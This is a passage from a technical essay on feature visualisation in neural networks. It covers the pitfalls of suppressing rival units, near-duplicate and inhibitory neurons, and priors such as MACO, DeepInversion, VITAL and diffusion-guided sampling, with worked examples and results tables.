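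For ordinary neurons, "active" needs a cut-off, because many are never exactly zero. Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied in a language model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. The list of neurons to suppress could therefore leave out most of the weakly active ones, but it may still be long. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous research group inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open language models need for each token (a word or piece of a word) to keep the rise in error to the same 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number across all layers rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Using a sparse autoencoder's features instead might not shorten the list. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora,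 Wu and colleagues, 2026) found neurons to be as sparse a basis as those features.

### Near-duplicates

Neuroscientists have tried to construct images that activate one neuron in the visual system and silence all the others. Burg, Zenkel and colleagues (2024) explain in *Most discriminative stimuli for functional cell type clustering* that this is often impossible because the recorded population contains several neurons of the same type, which respond to the same things.

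Artificial units have the same problem. If the two concepts in the earlier example overlapped by $\rho$ instead of 0.8, silencing the rival would leave the target with a fraction $\sqrt{1 - \rho^2}$ of its highest activation, which is 14% for an overlap of 0.99 and zero for exact duplicates. The image also becomes less informative as the overlap grows, because it shows only how the two units differ. For near-duplicates, that difference may be an accident of training.

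Larger networks may have more of these closely related concepts. Cammarata trained versions of GoogLeNet across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that a small network may have one neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger one has separate neurons for specific cars. Activating the small network's car neuron while suppressing every other unit could still produce a car, but doing the same for one of the larger network's car neurons would penalise everything that cars have in common.

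Some families of units detect a feature that varies continuously, such as orientation. *Curve Detectors* reports that GoogLeNet's curve neurons together cover every orientation. Neighbouring neurons respond most to curves at only slightly different angles, so suppressing the neighbours also penalises the target's own curve. It is better to leave the neighbours off the suppression list or to treat the family as a single target, as Burg and colleagues do by grouping neurons into clusters.

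### Parts and wholes

Suppose the target is a unit for dogs' ears and "dog" is on the list of rivals. A network recognises a dog partly by its ears, so one can write the activation of the "dog" unit as

$$a_{\text{dog}} = v\,a_{\text{ear}} + r$$

where $v$ is a positive weight and $r$ is the contribution of everything else, such as fur, eyes and a snout. The gradient of the contrastive objective $a_{\text{ear}} - \lambda a_{\text{dog}}$ is then

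$$(1 - \lambda v)\,\nabla a_{\text{ear}} - \lambda\,\nabla r$$

In the first term, the ear has lost part of its reward. If $\lambda v$ is greater than 1, the search removes the ear. Even with a smaller weight, the second term makes the search remove the fur and the snout, then add anything that counts as evidence against a dog. The result may be an ear on something that has never had ears, although the unit learned from ears on dogs.

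Activating "dog" while suppressing "ears" gives a dog with its ears missing or hidden. Activating a breed conflicts with suppressing its general category, since an image of a husky that must not activate "dog" has to lose nearly everything that makes it a husky.

Between layers, the network's weights show which units feed into which. Within one layer, or one dictionary of features, a dataset can help identify related concepts. Nearly every photograph that activates "dog's ear" should also activate "dog", but many photographs of dogs don't show the ears clearly. This asymmetry suggests that one concept belongs to the other, and that neither should be suppressed when activating the other.

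### Images of a difference

Activation atlases are maps of synthetic images that summarise many of a network's activations. OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* describes a version that compares two classes, such as woks and frying pans. As expected, the frying pans are squarer and the woks are rounder and deeper. But the network also uses noodles as evidence for a wok, and adding noodles to the corner of an image made the network misclassify it 45% of the time.

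An image that maximises "wok" and minimises "frying pan" would therefore probably contain noodles. It could leave out the metal and the handle, just as a comparison of two antelopes could leave out the horns. The noodles help explain the choice between the two classes, and they led to a successful attack on the classifier, but they are a misleading picture of what the "wok" unit responds to. The unit may get most of its activation from features that any pan has.

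The cat-and-car neuron shows how this could go wrong in a hidden layer. A researcher who wanted to see only its response to cars might list cat-face units as rivals. But if Cammarata is right that the neuron detects a V shape, which cat faces also contain, the penalty would work against that shape. The problem may be common. In an essay that thezvi quotes in *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata counts more than a hundred neurons in GoogLeNet that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. If cars and dogs were listed as rivals, the search would tend to remove that pose.

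Publishing the plain image next to the contrastive one lets readers see such losses. Features that appear only in the plain image may be ones the target shares with the suppressed concepts.

### Reading a concept and writing it

So far, a concept has been one direction in a layer. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, use two. The encoding direction $s_i$ is what the network adds to a layer's activations when concept $i$ is present, so it writes the concept. The decoding direction, or filter, $w_i$ reads out how much of the concept is there. For one patch of an image, they write the activations as

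$$x = \sum_i \alpha_i s_i + \text{distractors} + c$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the amount of concept $i$, the distractors are noise or unrelated information, and $c$ is a constant. To recover $\alpha_i$ from $w_i \cdot x$, up to that constant, the filter must satisfy $w_i \cdot s_i = 1$ and be at right angles to every other encoding direction and to the distractors. If the encoding directions overlap, the filter has to tilt away from its own concept's encoding direction to ignore the others.

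As an example, suppose a layer has two neurons, no distractors and no constant. The target's encoding direction is $s_1 = (1, 0)$ and the rival's is $s_2 = (0.8, 0.6)$. The target's filter must be perpendicular to $s_2$, so it points along $(0.6, -0.8)$. The rival's filter must be perpendicular to $s_1$, so it points along $(0, 1)$. The table gives the activations of length 1 that maximise each objective, and how much of each concept they contain.

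| Objective | Activations | Amount of target | Amount of rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target's filter alone | $(0.6, -0.8)$ | 1.67 | −1.33 |
| Target's filter, with the rival's filter held at zero | $(1, 0)$ | 1 | 0 |
| Target's encoding direction alone | $(1, 0)$ | 1 | 0 |
| Target's encoding direction, with the rival's encoding direction held at zero | $(0.6, -0.8)$ | 1.67 | −1.33 |

Whether suppression helps depends on whether the search uses filters or encoding directions. With filters, holding the rival at zero changes the result from the reading direction to the writing direction, which contains only the target. With encoding directions, maximising the target alone already gives the pure concept, and suppression changes the result to the reading direction, which includes a negative amount of the rival.

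In the first row, the rival's filter gives −0.8. A penalty on positive values would not change that, and plain subtraction would push it lower. Holding the rival at zero, which gives $(1, 0)$, therefore requires a penalty on departures from zero in both directions, such as the square of the rival's activation. If the encoding directions pointed partly away from each other, the filter would start at a positive value, and a penalty on positive values would be enough.

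An ordinary unit is a filter, since its activation is computed from its incoming weights. In a sparse autoencoder, the encoder reads a feature and the decoder writes it, so a researcher who maximises the match with a decoder vector is using an encoding direction. Neurons in language models also both read and write. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe how a neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the model's running state. That vector need not resemble the weights that make the neuron fire.

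Doumanoglou and colleagues estimate the encoding direction from the filter's output $z_i = w_i \cdot x$:

$$\hat{s}_i = \frac{\operatorname{cov}[x, z_i]}{\operatorname{var}[z_i]}$$

If the amount of the concept varies independently of everything else, the covariance is the encoding direction multiplied by the variance, so dividing by the variance recovers the direction. But concepts in real images are not always independent. A patch that shows a car does not usually show a tree, so the estimated direction for the car could include a negative amount of the tree's direction. The method therefore uses only patches in which the filter detects the concept. During training, it also penalises overlap between each filter and the other concepts' estimated encoding directions. In tests on synthetic data, this recovered the true pairs. The true directions in real vision networks are unknown, but a test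 based on activation maximisation supported the estimates.

The two-neuron example is easier than a real network. A search over pixels may not be able to produce the required activations, and suppression can remove a distractor only if it activates at least one of the concepts being suppressed.

### Absence and inhibition

A rival with an activation of zero may have found nothing to respond to, or it may have found both evidence for its concept and evidence against it. Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, separated these cases. They multiplied each activation in an earlier layer by the gradient of the unit with respect to that activation, which gives its contribution to the unit. They called the sum of the positive contributions $E^+$ and the size of the negative sum $E^-$, so that

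$$a(x) \approx E^+(x) - E^-(x)$$

where $a(x)$ is the value before the ReLU. The approximation worked well for most layers of the classifiers they tested, but poorly when they traced contributions all the way back to the pixels.

Hamblin and colleagues measured excitation and inhibition in a curve detector in GoogLeNet. Patches of uniform colour produced almost none of either. Other images, which they call maximally tense, produced a lot of both. Some of these had a curve at the preferred orientation in one place and an inhibiting curve elsewhere, while in others the excitation and inhibition came from the same spot. The curve detector can respond equally weakly to a tense image and a uniform patch.

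A contrastive objective penalises only $a(x)$, so the search can suppress "impala" either by removing the impala's features or by leaving them in and adding something that inhibits the unit. In the second case, a viewer would see impala features in an image that is supposed to exclude them, along with an inhibitor that has nothing to do with the hartebeest.

The inhibitor may also be hard to recognise. In GoogLeNet's first layer, the images that inhibit a unit most are roughly its preferred images with the colours reversed. Hamblin and colleagues saw no clear relation between the two in later layers. People in their experiment could learn to predict the inhibiting images from the exciting ones in the first layer but not in later layers. Suppressing a rival in a late layer could therefore add content that looks arbitrary even to someone who knows the rival well.

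Penalising $E^+$ instead of $a(x)$ would remove the reward for adding inhibitors. But if the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, the penalty would also count excitation from unrelated concepts as evidence for the rival, even when inhibition cancels it. Hamblin and colleagues found this kind of interference in small networks trained to compute the absolute values of six separate inputs. With twelve hidden neurons, each input affected only its own output. With ten, eight or six, an input also excited unrelated outputs, and inhibition cancelled the excitation.

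### How cleanly units separate concepts

Suppression would have little downside if every unit stood for one concept and no two units stood for the same one. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, measured how close sparse autoencoders come to this in language models. For each category in a labelled set of texts, they listed the 80 units with the highest average activation, then computed what share of the listed units appeared in every list. For four parts of speech, the share was about 38% in the original model and about 18% with a sparse autoencoder of 16,000 features. Suppressing a rival part of speech through one of these shared units would also penalise the target.

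They also compared the full range of each unit's activations across categories. Their separability score is 0 if a unit's activations have the same distribution for every category, and 1 if the distributions do not overlap. The averages for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, were:

| Texts | Original model | 16,000 features | 65,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
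| News topics | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Emotions | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| Encyclopaedia categories | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
| Named entities | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |

Suppression should therefore damage the target less with autoencoder features than with the model's raw activations. The gain may be smaller than it appears in the table, because any unit whose activations all come from one category scores 1, and this can happen by chance for a feature that rarely fires. The categories are also broad, so a unit that separates sport from business may not separate two breeds of dog.

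Fereidouni and colleagues then removed concepts by editing activations inside the model. This differs from changing an input, but it bears on how strongly to suppress a concept. When they weakened each activation according to how likely it was to come from the unwanted concept, the edit was more precise with the autoencoder than with the original model in 38 of 40 comparisons. When they set the relevant units to zero, it was more precise with the autoencoder in only 19 of 40. Forcing a rival concept to zero may therefore lose much of the benefit of cleaner units.

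Their "neurons" are entries in the model's running state. Cammarata examined the hidden neurons between those states, with more favourable results. The essay counts the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation as separate poles. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% or so had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a lower figure for the older GPT-2 XL, about 70% in a random sample of 500 neurons.

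If these estimates hold, suppressing a neuron will usually remove one family of related things, though that family can be wide. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Forcing it to zero to exclude the Titanic would also discourage steamships, and a penalty that begins only above a moderate activation would discourage them less. Cammarata says that the share of neurons with one function depends on how many weak activations one counts. According to Hindustan Times, Nanda is concerned that one can understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee a complete picture. Choosing rivals by their main functions could therefore suppress something that nobody had noticed.

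Another reason not to push rivals below zero is that their negative pole may have a separate function. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whose negative activations add the name "John" to the output, both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. A search that kept lowering this neuron as a rival could end up adding "John".

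Shone and Dunlap's finding that neurons rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once is reassuring for anyone who edits a neuron's output. When synthesising inputs, however, the drawbacks of suppressing a neuron still depend on everything that makes it fire. The neuron above makes the same contribution in a text about computer security and in one about the Bible, so an objective that holds it at zero would discourage both, even if the researcher wanted to exclude only one.

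## Keeping synthetic images recognisable

Researchers make synthetic images recognisable by adding a prior, which is a constraint or a generative model that keeps the image close to natural ones. Suppressing other concepts is not enough, because noise can also activate a unit. CaffeNet's "bell pepper" unit responds to fine-grained noise as well as to peppers, and slightly different noise may activate it while suppressing "cucumber". Priors range from a mild preference for smooth images to a second network that generates little except realistic images.

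### Why the search finds noise

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose that increasing any one of them by 1 would change the target's activation by 0.01 on average, upwards for some numbers and downwards for others. Moving every number by 0.01 in the direction that raises the activation, a change nobody would notice, then raises it by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 15. Drawing a pepper on a twentieth of the image would need changes twenty times as large for the same gain. The direction that raises the activation also varies from one pixel to the next, so the total change looks like noise.

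A rival penalty replaces the gradient $\nabla a_i$ with $\nabla a_i - \lambda \nabla a_j$, which is spread over all the pixels in the same way. For example, Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019), in *Dreaming to Distill*, started from random noise and minimised a classification loss for a chosen class $y$, such as the cross-entropy $-\log s_y(x)$. Minimising cross-entropy maximises log-softmax, so it already penalises every other class. They applied this method to a ResNet-34 classifier trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. The network put their example images in the intended classes, but the images still looked like noise.

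Yin and colleagues also measured how much of what the network had learned was present in such images. They trained a new network to copy the original network's answers on synthetic images alone, then tested it on real photographs from ten classes, where guessing would give 10% accuracy. Across three pairings of networks, training on the noise images gave about 13.5%. Adding smoothness penalties raised accuracy to between 30% and 40%, and constraining the original network's internal activations raised it to between 84% and 91%.

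### Smoothness penalties and random shifts

The mildest prior penalises differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$a(x) - \lambda \sum_{u,v} \big[(x_{u+1,v} - x_{u,v})^2 + (x_{u,v+1} - x_{u,v})^2\big]$$

Here $x_{u,v}$ is the pixel in column $u$ and row $v$. This is one form of the total variation penalty, and researchers often combine it with a penalty on the size of the pixel values.

In a row of ten pixels that alternate between 0 and 1, the nine squared differences between neighbouring pixels add up to 9. The sum is 1 for a single sharp edge from 0 to 1, and only 1/9 for a gradual ramp between the same values. The penalty therefore discourages noise most, but it also favours blurred outlines over sharp ones. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, raise the same objection to blurring the image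 at every step. One remedy is a filter that preserves edges. Another is to smooth the gradient instead of the image, so that fine detail can still build up if the gradient keeps pointing towards it.

Random shifts work differently. At each step, the computer moves the image by a few pixels, and perhaps rotates or rescales it, before calculating the activation. The search then maximises the average

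$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\,[\,a(\tau(x))\,]$$

over random transformations $\tau$. If a noise pattern alternates from pixel to pixel, moving it by one pixel reverses its effect, so its average contribution is close to zero. A pepper moved by one pixel is still a pepper.

Yin and colleagues tested how well smoothness penalties keep synthetic images of ImageNet classes recognisable. They call synthesis with these penalties DeepDream, after an earlier Google method. ResNet-50, the network used to make the images, classified all of them correctly. Four other ImageNet classifiers recognised only 6.7% to 28.0% of the same images, so much of what made ResNet-50 classify them correctly was specific to that network.

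### Optimising waves instead of pixels

The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a frequency, a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its peaks lie). Low frequencies carry broad areas of light and dark, while high frequencies carry fine detail and most of the noise.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert optimised the waves in their 2017 work on feature visualisation. As Fel and colleagues write the method, the image is

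$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(z \odot w)$$

where $z$ holds the adjustable wave coefficients, $w$ is a fixed set of weights that are larger for low frequencies, $\odot$ multiplies the two entry by entry, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns waves back into pixels. In plain gradient ascent, $w$ enters twice, once in the gradient and once when the new $z$ becomes an image. A wave with ten times the weight therefore changes a hundred times as fast. The search builds up broad shapes first, but nothing forbids fine noise if the search goes on long enough.

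Fel and colleagues found that this stops working in newer networks. They used a vision transformer to make ten images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and compared the average strength of each frequency with that in real photographs. The synthetic images had far more energy in the high frequencies, and adding more random transformations did not help. They did not see this excess in older networks such as VGG.

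Their own method, MACO, fixes the magnitudes and searches only for the phases. Fel and colleagues chose the phases because experiments on human vision have found that people recognise objects mainly by phase. The method has five steps:

1. Average the magnitude $r$ of each wave over a large set of real photographs. This has to be done only once.
2. Give every wave a random phase $\varphi$.
3. Build the image $x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})$.
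4. Add a little random noise, cut out a random crop (on average a quarter of the image), enlarge it and compute the target's activation.
5. Change the phases in the direction that raises the activation, and return to step 3.

The optimisation ran for 256 rounds. Fixing the magnitude of each frequency keeps high frequencies from exceeding their natural strength, with no penalty weight to tune. It also fixes the overall norm of the image, which Erhan and colleagues had to restore by rescaling after every step.

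Keeping synthetic images close to real photographs can limit how strongly they activate the target concept. For FlexiViT, a vision transformer, the full method reached an average logit of 5.1. Removing the crops and the added noise raised the logit to 11.7 but moved the images further from real photographs. Fel and colleagues also warn that a network may rely on features that natural magnitudes cannot express, in which case a faithful image would have to look less natural.

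### Matching what happens inside the network

Natural magnitudes do not guarantee natural objects, because an image with the right mix of frequencies can still repeat one eye fifty times. DeepInversion, the full method of Yin and colleagues, constrains the network's internal activations instead. It relies on batch normalisation layers, which many convolutional networks contain. During training, these layers keep a running mean and variance for every channel. The trained network therefore stores a summary of how real photographs activated it, and DeepInversion needs no photographs. It minimises

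$$-\log s_y(x) + R_{\text{smooth}}(x) + \alpha \sum_l \Big( \|\mu_l(x) - \bar\mu_l\| + \|\sigma_l^2(x) - \bar\sigma_l^2\| \Big)$$

where $\mu_l$ and $\sigma_l^2$ are the channel means and variances that the synthetic images produce in layer $l$, and $\bar\mu_l$ and $\bar\sigma_l^2$ are the stored values. $R_{\text{smooth}}$ contains the smoothness penalties. With the new term, the four other classifiers recognised between 80.1% and 94.4% of the images made for ResNet-50.

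The formula that Yin and colleagues published for DeepInversion uses a classification loss, so the method combines a contrastive objective with a prior. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) instead describes DeepInversion as optimising the logit.

The stored means and variances describe the whole training set, not one class. The search therefore works on a batch of images of different classes, and only the batch as a whole has to match these statistics. When Görgün and colleagues made the images one at a time, CLIP, a separate network that matches pictures with descriptions, recognised 4.7% of them, compared with 29.9% for batches of 64. They also note that DeepInversion does not work with vision transformers, which usually have no batch normalisation layers.

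A channel's mean and variance leave out a lot of information about its activations. The activations (0, 0, 1, 1) and (0.21, 0.21, 0.21, 1.37) both have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, but the first set has equal responses at two places and the second has a strong response at only one. If the channel detects eyes, the first set suggests a picture with two eyes and the second a picture with one.

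### VITAL and sort-matching

VITAL matches the complete set of activations in each channel to those of real images. It does not maximise the target's activation at all.

Suppose a channel has four positions, and the current synthetic image gives activations of (0.2, 0.9, 0.1, 0.5). In real images of the class, the sorted activations are (0, 0.1, 0.3, 2.0). VITAL assigns the largest real value to the strongest position, the next largest to the second strongest, and so on, which gives the goal (0.1, 2.0, 0, 0.3). The loss is the mean squared difference between the current activations and the goal, here 0.3175. Reducing it strengthens the second position and weakens the other three. If the image repeated an eye everywhere, the channel would have many strong activations instead of the few in a real image, and reducing the loss would remove the extra eyes.

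The full procedure is as follows:

1. Choose about 50 reference images. For a class, these are random training images with that label. For a hidden unit, they are the patches of training images that activate it most, with no more than one from each image.
2. Pass them through the network and sort the activations of every channel in several layers.
3. Average the sorted lists, so that there is one typical list for each channel.
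4. Start from a random image and change it by gradient descent until its own sorted activations match, shifting the image slightly at each step.

Görgün and colleagues also add light smoothness penalties and, as MACO does, fade out the parts of the finished image that the search hardly changed. Early layers contribute mostly colour and texture, while later layers contribute shape and more fine noise. Because sorting ignores where an activation occurs, the method can lose the arrangement of an object's parts. Its failures include a Persian cat with an unrealistic structure and a muddled ambulance.

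#### Removing features that merely occur together

For a hidden unit, matching all the activations would copy features the unit doesn't detect. If a unit detects ears and most of its reference patches show animals outdoors, the channels for grass will also be active, and the synthetic image will include grass.

VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by its relevance to the target before sorting. It computes relevance using layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the target, dividing the target's activation among the units that contributed to it. In one of Görgün and colleagues' examples, the target was an ear unit. One channel responding to an animal's ears and another responding to the background were both strongly active, but only the first was relevant to the target. Weighting by relevance largely removed the background.

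Relevance weighting is more precise than a rival penalty because it removes grass only if the target does not depend on it. The image for the classifier that took grass as evidence for a Malamute would still contain grass. But relevance weighting can make an image harder to understand. For the class "agaric", a kind of mushroom, it left only the cap and its colouring, since the network relied little on the stem. Görgün and colleagues therefore used it for hidden units but left it out of their main tests on classes.

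### Classification accuracy as a measure of selectivity

Görgün and colleagues made three images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with each method and gave them back to the network. If the network returns the intended class, the target's logit is higher than those of all 999 rivals, so the accuracy measures selectivity. They also asked CLIP to choose among the 1,000 class names. The results for ResNet50 were:

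| Method | ResNet50 returns the intended class | CLIP returns the intended class | Distance from real images (FID) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 21.30% | 6.73% | 422 |
| MACO | 29.43% | 12.87% | 361 |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.90% | 36 |
| VITAL | 99.90% | 66.62% | 59 |
| Real photographs | not given | 69.11% | not given |

FID compares the distributions of real and synthetic images in a network's late activations. It favours VITAL and DeepInversion here because both match activations during the search.

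The Fourier and MACO searches maximised the target's logit, but another class scored higher for at least 70% of their images. VITAL's images are selective even though its objective has no term for the other classes. Its reference images are photographs of one class, which the network already separates from the others, so it also separates an image with the same internal activations.

Inherited selectivity is no stronger than that of the photographs. For the class "tiger", the published probabilities were:

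| Image | Tiger | Second-highest class |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 0.8625 | tiger cat, 0.1363 |
| MACO | 0.5752 | apiary, 0.1616 |
| DeepInversion | 0.9984 | tiger cat, 0.0013 |
| VITAL | 0.8609 | tiger cat, 0.1382 |

The odds of "tiger" against "tiger cat" are about 6 to 1 for both VITAL and the photographs, but about 770 to 1 for DeepInversion, whose objective suppresses the other classes. VITAL's image better represents a typical tiger, but showing what separates a tiger from a tiger cat would still require penalising "tiger cat". MACO's second-ranked class was "apiary" (a place for keeping bees), which suggests that its image contained patterns unrelated to tigers.

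A classifier can assign the intended class to a synthetic image that is not recognisable. Plug-In Inversion, another method in the comparison, relies on random transformations. Its images reached 100% accuracy on ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, but only 2% on CLIP. A classifier's accuracy can also fail to reflect real changes in the images. When Görgün and colleagues added 20 images of other classes to VITAL's reference set, ResNet50's accuracy stayed at 99.9%, while CLIP's fell from 66.6% to 47.3%.

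The low figure for MACO, 29.43%, also needs caution because it describes one set-up rather than the method in general. Fel and colleagues gave their MACO images for three networks to six classifiers that had played no part in making them, and these classifiers recognised between 48% and 97% of the images. It would be strange if other networks usually recognised the images but the network that produced them usually did not. The two groups used different networks, software and image sizes. In Görgün and colleagues' tests, enlarging the MACO images from 224 to 1,024 pixels a side lowered the accuracy on ResNet50 from 29.43% to 2.10%. In both groups' tests, MACO usually did better than the Fourier method.

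VITAL's advantage extends to hidden units. Görgün and colleagues compared synthetic images for 90 hidden units in ResNet50 with the 50 photographs that activated each unit most. A randomly chosen VITAL image activated the unit more than a randomly chosen one of these photographs about 56% of the time. The figure was 31% for the Fourier method and 26% for MACO, even though those two methods are designed to maximise the activation and VITAL is not.

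VITAL can also separate the meanings of a polysemantic unit, because the references determine the content. Görgün and colleagues grouped the patches that activated one channel and made an image for each group. One image showed a burrito and the other a dog's body. MACO had produced a single image for the same channel. This works only for meanings that appear in the dataset and fall into different groups.

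### Searching through a generator

A generator is a network trained to turn a short list of numbers, called a code, into a realistic image. If $G$ is the generator and $z$ the code, the search becomes

$$z^* = \arg\max_z \; a(G(z)) - \lambda \|z\|$$

The generator produces an image from the current code. The computer then measures the target's activation, backpropagates the gradient through both networks to the code, and updates only the code. The optimisation can no longer arrive at noise, because the generator cannot produce it. The penalty on $\|z\|$ keeps the code in the range the generator was trained on.

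Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced this method, DGN-AM, in 2016 and used it to produce their images of hartebeests and impalas. They trained the generator to reconstruct photographs from a classifier's hidden activations. The later Plug & Play method added a learned prior that favours plausible codes.

Any contrastive objective can replace $a$, since the gradient passes through the generator in the same way. The search can then find only differences that the generator can draw. If the generator always draws impalas and hartebeests with the same horns, no penalty on "impala" will reveal that the network distinguishes them by their horns.

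VisCoIN, a concept network from 2025, has a built-in pretrained generator. Like the self-explaining network of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, it learns its concepts together with its predictions and has to reconstruct the input from those concepts. The generator does the reconstruction, so the result is a realistic picture. To show a concept, VisCoIN takes a real image, raises that concept's value, leaves the others unchanged and generates the image again. The difference between the two pictures illustrates the concept. Holding the other values fixed resembles a constraint on rival concepts, but those values may change when the network processes the new picture.

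### Diffusion models steered by prompts

Diffusion models produce more varied and realistic images than earlier generators, and many of them follow a written prompt. DiffExplainer searches for a prompt that activates the target. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, write its objective as

$$c^* = \arg\max_c \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x \mid c)}\,[\,a(x)\,]$$

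where $c$ is the prompt as the diffusion model represents it internally, and $p(x \mid c)$ is the distribution of images it produces for that prompt. The search does not have to use real words. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the prompt began with "photo of", followed by a few adjustable lists of numbers in place of words. The computer generates an image, measures the activation and adjusts these numbers.

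Generating images from prompts suits a classifier's output units, whose concepts have names. Hidden units may respond to a texture or an angle that no prompt describes well. Zhou and colleagues found that DiffExplainer's images for hidden features often showed different content from the photographs that activated those features most. DEXTER, a related method restricted to real words, did worse. For one feature, its best image had an activation of 1.4, compared with about 15 for the other methods.

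### Energy-guided diffusion

Zhou and colleagues' own method, EnergyDPS, removes the prompt and steers the diffusion model with the target's activation. It draws samples from a distribution, whereas the earlier methods search for one best image.

#### The target distribution

Let $p(x)$ be the distribution of natural images and $s(x)$ the activation of the target. The aim is a new distribution $q$ whose images activate the target with an average of at least $m$ and which otherwise differs from $p$ as little as possible. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the difference:

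$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \int q(x) \log \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\, dx$$

To minimise it under the activation constraint, one adds a multiplier $\beta \geq 0$ for the constraint and another, $\gamma$, to make the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\int q \log \frac{q}{p}\,dx \;-\; \beta\Big(\int q\,s\,dx - m\Big) \;+\; \gamma\Big(\int q\,dx - 1\Big)$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to $q(x)$ is zero for every image:

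$$\log \frac{q(x)}{p(x)} + 1 - \beta s(x) + \gamma = 0$$

Solving for $q$ gives

$$q_\beta(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \int p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}\,dx$$

If natural images already have an average activation of at least $m$, $\beta$ is zero and nothing changes. Otherwise, the average rises steadily with $\beta$, and one increases $\beta$ until the average reaches $m$.

Suppose that 90% of natural images are landscapes with an activation of 0, 9% are impalas with an activation of 1, and 1% are hartebeests with an activation of 2. With $\beta = \ln 10$, each additional unit of activation makes an image ten times as likely relative to the others. The shares become 32%, 32% and 36%, and the average activation rises from 0.11 to 1.04. Two images with the same activation keep their natural proportions, so an image that looks like noise stays extremely rare unless its activation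 is high enough to offset its low natural probability.

If $s(x) = \log p(y \mid x)$ and $\beta = 1$, then $q_\beta$ is the distribution of natural images of class $y$, which was the starting point of the argument for log-softmax.

Zhou and colleagues prefer samples to a single optimum because the most probable point of a distribution can be quite unlike its typical members. For example, if each pixel is drawn independently from a normal distribution with a mean of zero, the most probable image is a uniform grey, but almost every sample is speckled. With 1,000 pixels, the chance that a sample is at most half the typical distance from the grey image is below $10^{-61}$.

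#### The sampling loop

Nobody can write down $p(x)$ for natural images, so a diffusion model trained on ImageNet stands in for it. EnergyDPS changes the model's usual procedure in one place:

1. Start with an image $x_N$ of pure noise.
2. At step $i$, have the diffusion model estimate $u_\theta(x_i, i)$, the direction in which the noisy image becomes more probable.
3. Use it to predict the finished image:
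$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_i + (1 - \bar\alpha_i)\,u_\theta(x_i, i)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_i}}$$
where $\bar\alpha_i$ is a fixed number that says how much of the original image remains at that noise level.
4. Compute the slightly less noisy image $x'_{i-1}$ as the diffusion model normally would, by combining $x_i$, $\hat{x}_0$ and a little fresh noise.
5. Give $\hat{x}_0$ to the network under study and push the image towards a higher activation:
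$$x_{i-1} = x'_{i-1} + \zeta_i\,\beta\,\nabla_{x_i} s(\hat{x}_0)$$
where $\zeta_i$ is a step size.
6. Continue from step 2 until no noise remains.

The activation is computed on the predicted clean image because the network under study was trained on clean pictures, not partly denoised ones. The same diffusion model works for any unit without further training.

The loop only approximates $q_\beta$. Zhou and colleagues proved that exact sampling is possible with a correction for every noise level, but nobody knows those corrections in advance, so the loop uses the gradient in step 5 instead. Zhou and colleagues also stop applying this gradient once the activation passes a preset cap.

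They tested EnergyDPS on DINOv3, an image network trained without labels, using features from a variant of a sparse autoencoder. For 100 features, they adjusted each method to reach an activation of about 16 and scored the images with two automatic measures of image quality. EnergyDPS had the highest average on both, leading clearly on one and only slightly ahead of DiffExplainer on the other. It took 96 seconds per image, compared with 217 for DiffExplainer. Their comparison with MACO is less certain because they expand the name as "masked augmentation-consistency optimization" and describe a search over pixels, whereas Fel and colleagues' method searches over phases.

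The samples also show how the content changes with activation. At low activations, one feature produced green surfaces with lines like those of a tennis court. At high activations, it produced a tennis ball, and the surroundings varied more. A search for the single strongest image would probably have shown only the ball.

### Adding rivals to the target distribution

EnergyDPS has no rivals, but the derivation has room for them. Let $h_j(x)$ be the activation of rival $j$, and require its average to be at most $c_j$. Each limit adds a term $\eta_j(\int q\,h_j\,dx - c_j)$ to the expression above, with $\eta_j \geq 0$, and the solution becomes

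$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,\exp\Big(\beta s(x) - \sum_j \eta_j h_j(x)\Big)$$

This is an unpublished extension of Zhou and colleagues' mathematics, and they did not test it. They solved the case of a second score with a lower limit, which adds a positive term to the exponent. Using $-h_j$ as that score turns the lower limit into an upper limit on $h_j$.

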